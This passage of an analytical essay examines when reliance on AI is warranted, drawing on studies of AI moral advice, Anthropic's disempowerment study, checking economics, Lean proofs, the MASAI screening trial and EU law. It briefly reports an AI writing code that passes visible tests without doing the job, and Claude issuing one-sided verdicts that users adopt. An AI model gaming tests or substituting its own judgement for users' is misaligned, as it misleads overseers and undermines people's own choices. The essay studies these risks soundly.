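Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, add two improvements. They used only dilemmas published after GPT-4's release, so it could not have seen Appiah's answers in training, and they included raters with relevant training, seventeen of whom were clergy or academics who work on ethics. When people rated single pieces of advice for usefulness, their ratings of GPT-4's and Appiah's advice did not differ significantly. When people saw both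 answers without labels, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so the result is compatible with a clear preference for either GPT-4 or Appiah.

In the main experiment, with 642 new participants, 72.6% of one group said they would prefer a human expert's advice to that of an AI such as ChatGPT. Among people who read both answers with the sources labelled, 53.2% preferred Appiah's, compared with 46.3% of those who read them without labels. Meincke and colleagues conclude that seeing good advice reduces people's aversion to AI. That may be true, but the first group said whom they would want to ask, while the others said which answer was more useful, and someone can find a machine's answer useful and still want to talk to a person.

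These ratings show that readers find the advice helpful, well argued and mostly free of mistakes obvious enough to put them off, but not that the advice is right. If 60% of readers think it is acceptable to break a certain promise, advice that permits it will probably get good ratings, whether or not breaking it is right. The raters also weren't the people with the dilemma, and nobody checked what happened to anyone who took the advice. Ethicists are better able than most readers to spot a bad argument, but they disagree about many hard cases.

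*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which people received advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice influenced their judgements whether or not it came with a reason, so readers may not be responding to the arguments.

### Does the verdict depend on the wording?

People can test moral advice for consistency without agreeing on the right answers. If two descriptions of a quarrel contain the same relevant facts, they should lead to the same verdict. If a system gives different verdicts, at least one is wrong, unless the case is so close that either would be acceptable.

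In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) applied this test to four models from 2024 and 2025. They used 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A model could blame the narrator, the other person, both or neither, or say it needed more information. The researchers then changed either the story or the way they asked for a verdict.

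| What changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three runs of the same text) | 8.3% |
| Irrelevant details | 7.5% |
| A remark hinting at who was to blame | 10.8% |
| Point of view, such as "the main person" instead of "I" | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, placed in a separate system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

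Small edits made no more difference than running the same text again, but changing the point of view made a large difference. If each dilemma has one right verdict, a 24.3% rate of change means that at least 12% of the verdicts on the two versions were wrong. The last three rows are not directly comparable with the others because they come from a smaller sample with equal numbers of each verdict. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other person, and those verdicts were by far the most stable.

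With no instructions, the share of replies that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. This condition is the closest to ordinary use, so a chatbot may blame people who simply tell it their story much less often than it would if asked for a verdict. The figure is approximate because another model sorted the free-form replies into categories, and human annotators agreed only moderately on how to sort them.

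Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". PsyPost, in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes a systematic yes–no bias in models that people did not show. A model biased towards "no" might answer "no" to both "Should I tell her?" and "Should I keep it from her?"

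People's moral judgements also shift with the order and wording of questions. According to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), researchers have not settled whether models are more sensitive to these changes than people are.

Some changes in a story ought to affect the verdict. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages, then changed a detail that might matter morally. After changes such as making the hostages the narrator's family or describing their terror, most models became about 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the moral rule. In a survey of 132 people, human judgements moved in the same direction, but people responded most strongly to family ties, while most models responded most strongly to explicit statements of the consequences. The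 survey can't show which response is better, because whether family ties justify killing is itself a moral question.

### Questions about one's own life

Whether someone should leave her job depends largely on her own aims. A person who values free time over income has a reason to choose differently from someone with the opposite priorities, and neither needs to be mistaken. A chatbot can estimate what she would give up with each option and point out that two of her aims conflict. But if she asks it to decide without telling it how she ranks those aims, its recommendation has to rely on a ranking from somewhere else.

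Anthropic's example of how this can go wrong is also about someone deciding whether to quit a job. After talking to Claude, he starts to give more weight to titles and pay than to the creative fulfilment he actually cares about. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations where this could happen. The paper lists both Sharma, who led the project, and McCain as affiliated with Anthropic. The researchers consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

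A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers measured "disempowerment potential", or signs that a conversation could have one of these effects. They took about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One model filtered out conversations where the issue hardly arises, such as technical ones, and another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For value judgements, the mild level covers people who occasionally ask for the model's opinion but keep the final say. At the moderate level, people regularly ask for verdicts, such as whether they are a good person. At the severe level, they systematically hand over moral judgement to the model. Anthropic's summary of the research gives these approximate rates.

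| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have nearly 50,000 such cases involving value judgements. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. In the value-judgement cases, Claude typically told users that a partner was "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and seldom disputed them.

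Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential, but below average when there were signs that the user had actually made a value judgement or taken an action that didn't reflect their values. That drop is partly a result of how the signs were defined, since one of them was the user expressing regret. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave favourable ratings.

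Training on such ratings could therefore reward a model for taking over people's judgements. The researchers tested a standard Anthropic reward model on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering ones were.

The study has several weaknesses. A Claude model rated Claude's conversations, and although more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, moderate and severe are only one level apart. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they would miss someone who regretted following the advice a month later and never mentioned it. Users who give a thumbs up or down may differ from those who don't. Moderate and severe potential became more common in the conversations users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, but this could reflect a change in which users gave ratings.

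### Can advice clarify a person's values?

People can ask for advice without giving up their own judgement. Sharma and colleagues allow for this in their "none" level for value judgements, which describes a model that helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives. Suppose a chatbot asks the woman with the job question what she would miss if she left, and she realises that she likes the work and only dislikes her manager. She may then ask for a transfer for her own reasons. Even a blunt verdict can help. If the chatbot tells her to resign and she feels disappointed, she has learned something about what she wants, as people sometimes do when they flip a coin.

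Defenders of advice can also argue that people have always changed their values after talking to friends, reading novels or listening to sermons. A change in what the woman cares about is not a distortion if she still endorses it after thinking it over and learning how it came about. A single transcript can't show whether she would, so some of the conversations the researchers flagged may have done people good.

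There is little evidence yet on how often this happens. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI, and neither found discernible long-term benefits for psychological health or well-being. But someone can become clearer about her values without feeling any better, and the trials would not have detected that.

Sharma and colleagues also argue that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI that substitutes its own value judgements, however well-intentioned, risks disempowering the user. This is persuasive for the job question, where she is deciding about her own life. It is less persuasive when someone else will bear the consequences, as in Enoch's example of the war. If a man asks whether he may secretly read his girlfriend's messages, an answer that only helps him clarify his values leaves out her claim to privacy.

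## When is reliance warranted in practice?

People who agree about what they want still have to decide how far to rely on a system to get it. Nobody can settle this for AI in general, but a person or institution can usually answer six narrower questions about a particular use.

1. Has someone tested the system on cases like this one?
2. Does anyone find out how the cases turn out, and do the results reach the people who run and use the system?
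3. Can someone check an answer for less than it would cost to produce it?
4. What would a mistake cost, and could anyone undo it?
5. Has anyone tried out the whole arrangement, including the people who act on the answers?
6. Who answers for mistakes?

Reliance can be reasonable even if some of the answers are unfavourable. If someone can check the system's output fully and with little effort, the system doesn't need a good record. If a mistake would be harmless, as with a chatbot's pasta recipe, the output may not need a check either. A record matters most when mistakes are serious and nobody can check the output before acting on it. Holding someone responsible for a system's mistakes gives that person a reason to keep testing it, though it doesn't in itself make the system more accurate.

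### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that an answer is wrong, L the loss if someone acts on a wrong answer, c the chance that a check catches the mistake, and k the cost of the check. The check is worthwhile if

p × L × c > k.

If a system is wrong 2% of the time, a mistake costs $10,000, and a check catches 80% of mistakes, the check is worth up to 0.02 × 10,000 × 0.8 = $160. That might pay for half an hour of a lawyer's time but not a full day. If someone could undo the mistake for $1,000, the same check would be worth only $16.

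The formula assumes that the checker never overrules a right answer. Suppose she overrules 1% of them, and each of these mistakes also costs $10,000. This adds an average loss of 0.98 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $98 per answer, so the check is now worth only $62.

Users often don't know how often a system is wrong, but they can estimate an upper limit using a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three. If a user has checked n similar answers and all were right, she can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. After 30 right answers, the rate could still be close to 10%, which would make the check in the example worth up to $800. After 300, the rate is probably below 1%, which would make the check worth at most $80. It makes sense to check nearly everything at first and less later on, and to start again if the developer replaces the model or the user begins asking a different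 kind of question.

The formula shows whether to check an answer, not whether to use the system. In the original example, the check still misses a fifth of the mistakes, and those missed mistakes cost an average of $40 per answer. If no available check would catch any mistakes, checking is worth nothing, but the expected loss is still $200 per answer. The user then has to compare that loss with the cost of doing without the system, or find a way to make mistakes less expensive.

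### Proofs and tested code

Some checks are so good that the reliability of the source hardly matters. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. Anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works, even if the answer came from a program that often gives false answers.

Mathematicians can check a proof by writing it in Lean, a programming language whose small core program, the kernel, checks whether each step follows logically. A faulty step fails the check however convincing it looks. In late 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, took about six hours to find a Lean proof for problem 124 on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Lean checked the proof in about a minute. In January 2026, Kevin Barreto used Aristotle together with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728 on the list, again with a proof in Lean. Mathematicians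 who trust the kernel can accept these proofs without trusting either AI system.

They also have to read the statement that Lean checked, because a correct proof may be of the wrong statement. The version of problem 124 that Aristotle proved was easier than one in an earlier paper, which remained unsolved. The original wording of problem 728 allowed trivial answers, so people had to work out what Erdős had probably meant before a proof was of interest.

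The same can happen with software. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list of names and asks an AI system to prove that the program's output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list is never out of order. The company forgot to require that the output contain the same names as the input. Lean can't detect this omission, but a person who reads the requirement carefully might.

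Ordinary software tests are weaker than proofs because they cover only the inputs that someone tried. By the rule of three, a program that handles 300 randomly chosen inputs correctly probably fails on fewer than 1% of inputs of the same kind. But an attacker who can choose the input may pick one that fails. An AI system that can see the tests may also write code that passes them without doing the job, so it is safer to keep some tests hidden from it.

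### Letting the system decide some cases

When people can't check every answer, they can use selective deferral, letting a system decide the cases it is confident about and reviewing the rest themselves. For example, if a clinic has 1,000 scans and the system is confident about 700, staff would review the other 300.

| Who decides | Right on the 700 confident cases | Right on the 300 doubtful cases | Total right |
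|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 693 | 225 | 918 |
| People alone | 665 | 270 | 935 |
| Program for confident cases, people for doubtful ones | 693 | 270 | 963 |

Dividing the work does better than using the program or people alone because the program is more confident on the cases it handles well. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the clinic would in effect be dividing the scans at random, and the total would be about 923, worse than people alone.

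The clinic also needs to know how well people do on the doubtful cases. These tend to be harder, so people's average accuracy is a poor guide. If people got only 200 of the 300 right, the clinic would do better to let the program decide those too.

A program may also report high confidence on a case unlike any in its training data, such as a scan from a new machine. The clinic should therefore send unfamiliar kinds of cases to people, even when the program reports high confidence. It should also have people review a random sample of the high-confidence cases, since otherwise nobody may notice when the program starts getting them wrong.

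### MASAI: a trial of a whole arrangement

MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial led by Kristina Lång, tested a more cautious arrangement, in which a program helped decide how much attention radiologists gave each scan. At least one radiologist still read every scan. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's design and the cancers found at screening.

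Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each scan without AI, as is standard in Europe. In the other, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software failed to analyse 342 scans, and these received the standard reading.

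Transpara also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but the researchers told them to turn on the marks only after reading the scan themselves. The researchers hoped the scores would lead radiologists to raise fewer false alarms among women with low scores, who rarely have cancer, and to miss fewer cancers among women with high scores.

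*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening was due. The table includes results from both papers.

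| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms.

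The result for interval cancers is less clear. The researchers had decided in advance to count the new arrangement as no worse than the old one if they could rule out a 20% higher rate. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the arrangement passed. But the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), based on the journal's announcement, nevertheless reports that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%.

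Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Random assignment should have produced two groups with about the same number of cancers, but by the end of the follow-up doctors had found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Part of this gap may be chance. Some of the extra cancers may be ones that would have appeared later, and finding them early could help. Others may never have caused harm, and finding those, which is called overdiagnosis, leads to needless treatment. Both kinds raise sensitivity, so the higher figure doesn't by itself show that patients benefited.

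Radiologists found three cases of the least aggressive type of ductal carcinoma in situ in each group, which is somewhat reassuring because this very early cancer is a common source of overdiagnosis. But they found 100 low-grade invasive cancers with AI and 67 without it. Later screening rounds should help explain the gap, because if AI mostly found cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer left to find. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

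MASAI's radiologists used their own judgement alongside the program. They were told to recall women in the highest-risk group, about 1.2% of those scanned, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of that group. Most were experienced, and they could learn from the results of recalled women's follow-up tests. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have improved with practice, since the number of cancers found rose by 20% in an early analysis and by 29% in the full trial.

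How staff use a program also seems to matter. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, that combined AI with radiologists in other ways and found only 4–5% more cancers. They think differences in software and in how radiologists received the information may explain the smaller increase. A hospital that buys the same program but shows its marks first, or hires less experienced readers, can't assume it will get MASAI's results.

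The MASAI trial took place in one country, with one make of scanner and one AI system, and the researchers did not record women's ethnicity. The software has since changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares the version used in the trial with a newer one on past scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but it did no better on interval cancers (44.5% against 45.0%). This suggests the update is an improvement, but a hospital would still need to monitor how its radiologists perform with it.

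### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The system must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use these systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it poses certain risks, they must suspend its use and notify the authorities. They must also tell people when a listed high-risk system makes, or helps make, decisions about them.

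These rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed their start dates in July 2026, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current ones. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains which uses they cover.

| Kind of system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, including recruitment, credit, education, law enforcement and the courts | 2 December 2027 |
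| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which made the change, refers to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. It also relaxes a duty that already applied to all organisations using AI. They had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to help staff learn about it.

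Some systems may never have to meet the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. A system on the market before the relevant date is subject to the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities face a separate requirement. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, as warning that a hiring system sold before the deadline could stay exempt from the rules indefinitely. Developers therefore have a reason to sell such systems early and then avoid major changes, even ones that would improve the systems.

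The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let people ask for human intervention and contest the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it. So a lender can't always avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on the result.

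The AI Act assumes that competent people who can override a system will catch its serious mistakes. The evidence for this is mixed. Even doctors who had taken a course on AI made more mistakes when a model's advice was wrong, so knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. People who oversee good systems also get little practice at spotting mistakes. If a system makes one mistake in 1,000 cases and an official reviews 40 cases a day, she will come across a mistake about once every 25 working days, and may not recognise it.

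The Act generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it when a system identifies people at a distance, such as by matching faces in a crowd. If each person independently misses 20% of false matches, both will miss only 4%. The benefit will be smaller if both start from the program's answer and are misled by the same resemblance. The Act allows exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

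MASAI suggests that oversight can work when overseers are skilled, form their own view first and later learn whether they were right. Articles 14 and 26 require overseers to have competence and authority, but neither requires organisations to measure how many mistakes their overseers catch. An organisation could measure this by secretly adding cases with known errors, much as airport security services insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. This would give a measured value for c, the catch rate in the checking formula, which organisations otherwise have to guess.

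### Four cases compared

The same questions lead to quite different conclusions about relying on AI to predict a protein's structure, read a breast scan, help decide whether to jail someone before trial, or advise a chatbot user on leaving a job.

| | Protein structure | Breast screening | Pre-trial detention | Career question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on similar cases? | Yes, for many kinds of protein | Yes, in Sweden | Partly, since outcomes exist only for people whom judges released | Rarely, except for factual parts |
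| Outcomes known? | When a laboratory determines the structure | Mostly, from tests and later diagnoses | Only after release | Only for the option she chooses |
| Cheap check? | No, but later experiments can expose errors | A second reading is fairly cheap | No | Yes for facts, no for the verdict |
| Cost of a mistake? | Usually wasted research | A missed cancer or needless treatment | Lost liberty, or harm to a victim | Lost income or years in the wrong job |
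| Whole arrangement tried? | Not as a single arrangement | Yes, in a randomised trial | Rarely, and with little effect in Dane County | No |
| Who answers for mistakes? | The researchers who use the prediction | The screening programme and its doctors | The court | Mostly the person herself |

A biologist can reasonably use an AlphaFold2 prediction to choose her next experiment if the protein resembles tested ones and the program's confidence is high. If the prediction is wrong, the experiment will often reveal the error by failing. She should be more careful about publishing the structure as established or spending years on a drug based on it, because the loss would be larger and other people might rely on her mistake.

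The evidence supports using the arrangement tested in the MASAI trial in breast screening programmes similar to Sweden's. It doesn't support letting the AI system read scans alone, a point Gommers also makes in a quote published by ecancer. A programme that adopts the arrangement should track its recalls and interval cancers, especially if its population or equipment differs from the trial's.

Pre-trial detention is much harder to justify on this basis. A court can discover a mistaken release but not a mistaken detention, so it has better grounds for using a score to reconsider a planned detention than to justify one. A mistaken release can still cause serious harm, but the court can measure how often that happens and change the rule.

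The woman deciding whether to leave her job should judge each part of a chatbot's answer separately. Suppose the answer gives her notice period as one month. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance this is wrong, and that a mistake would cost her $3,000. Reading her contract would almost certainly reveal the mistake, so it is worth up to about $150 of her time. The few minutes it takes are worth far less than that.

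No such check exists for the chatbot's verdict that she should resign. If she is still inclined to follow it, she can find another job first or ask for a few months' unpaid leave, which would limit the damage if the verdict proves wrong.
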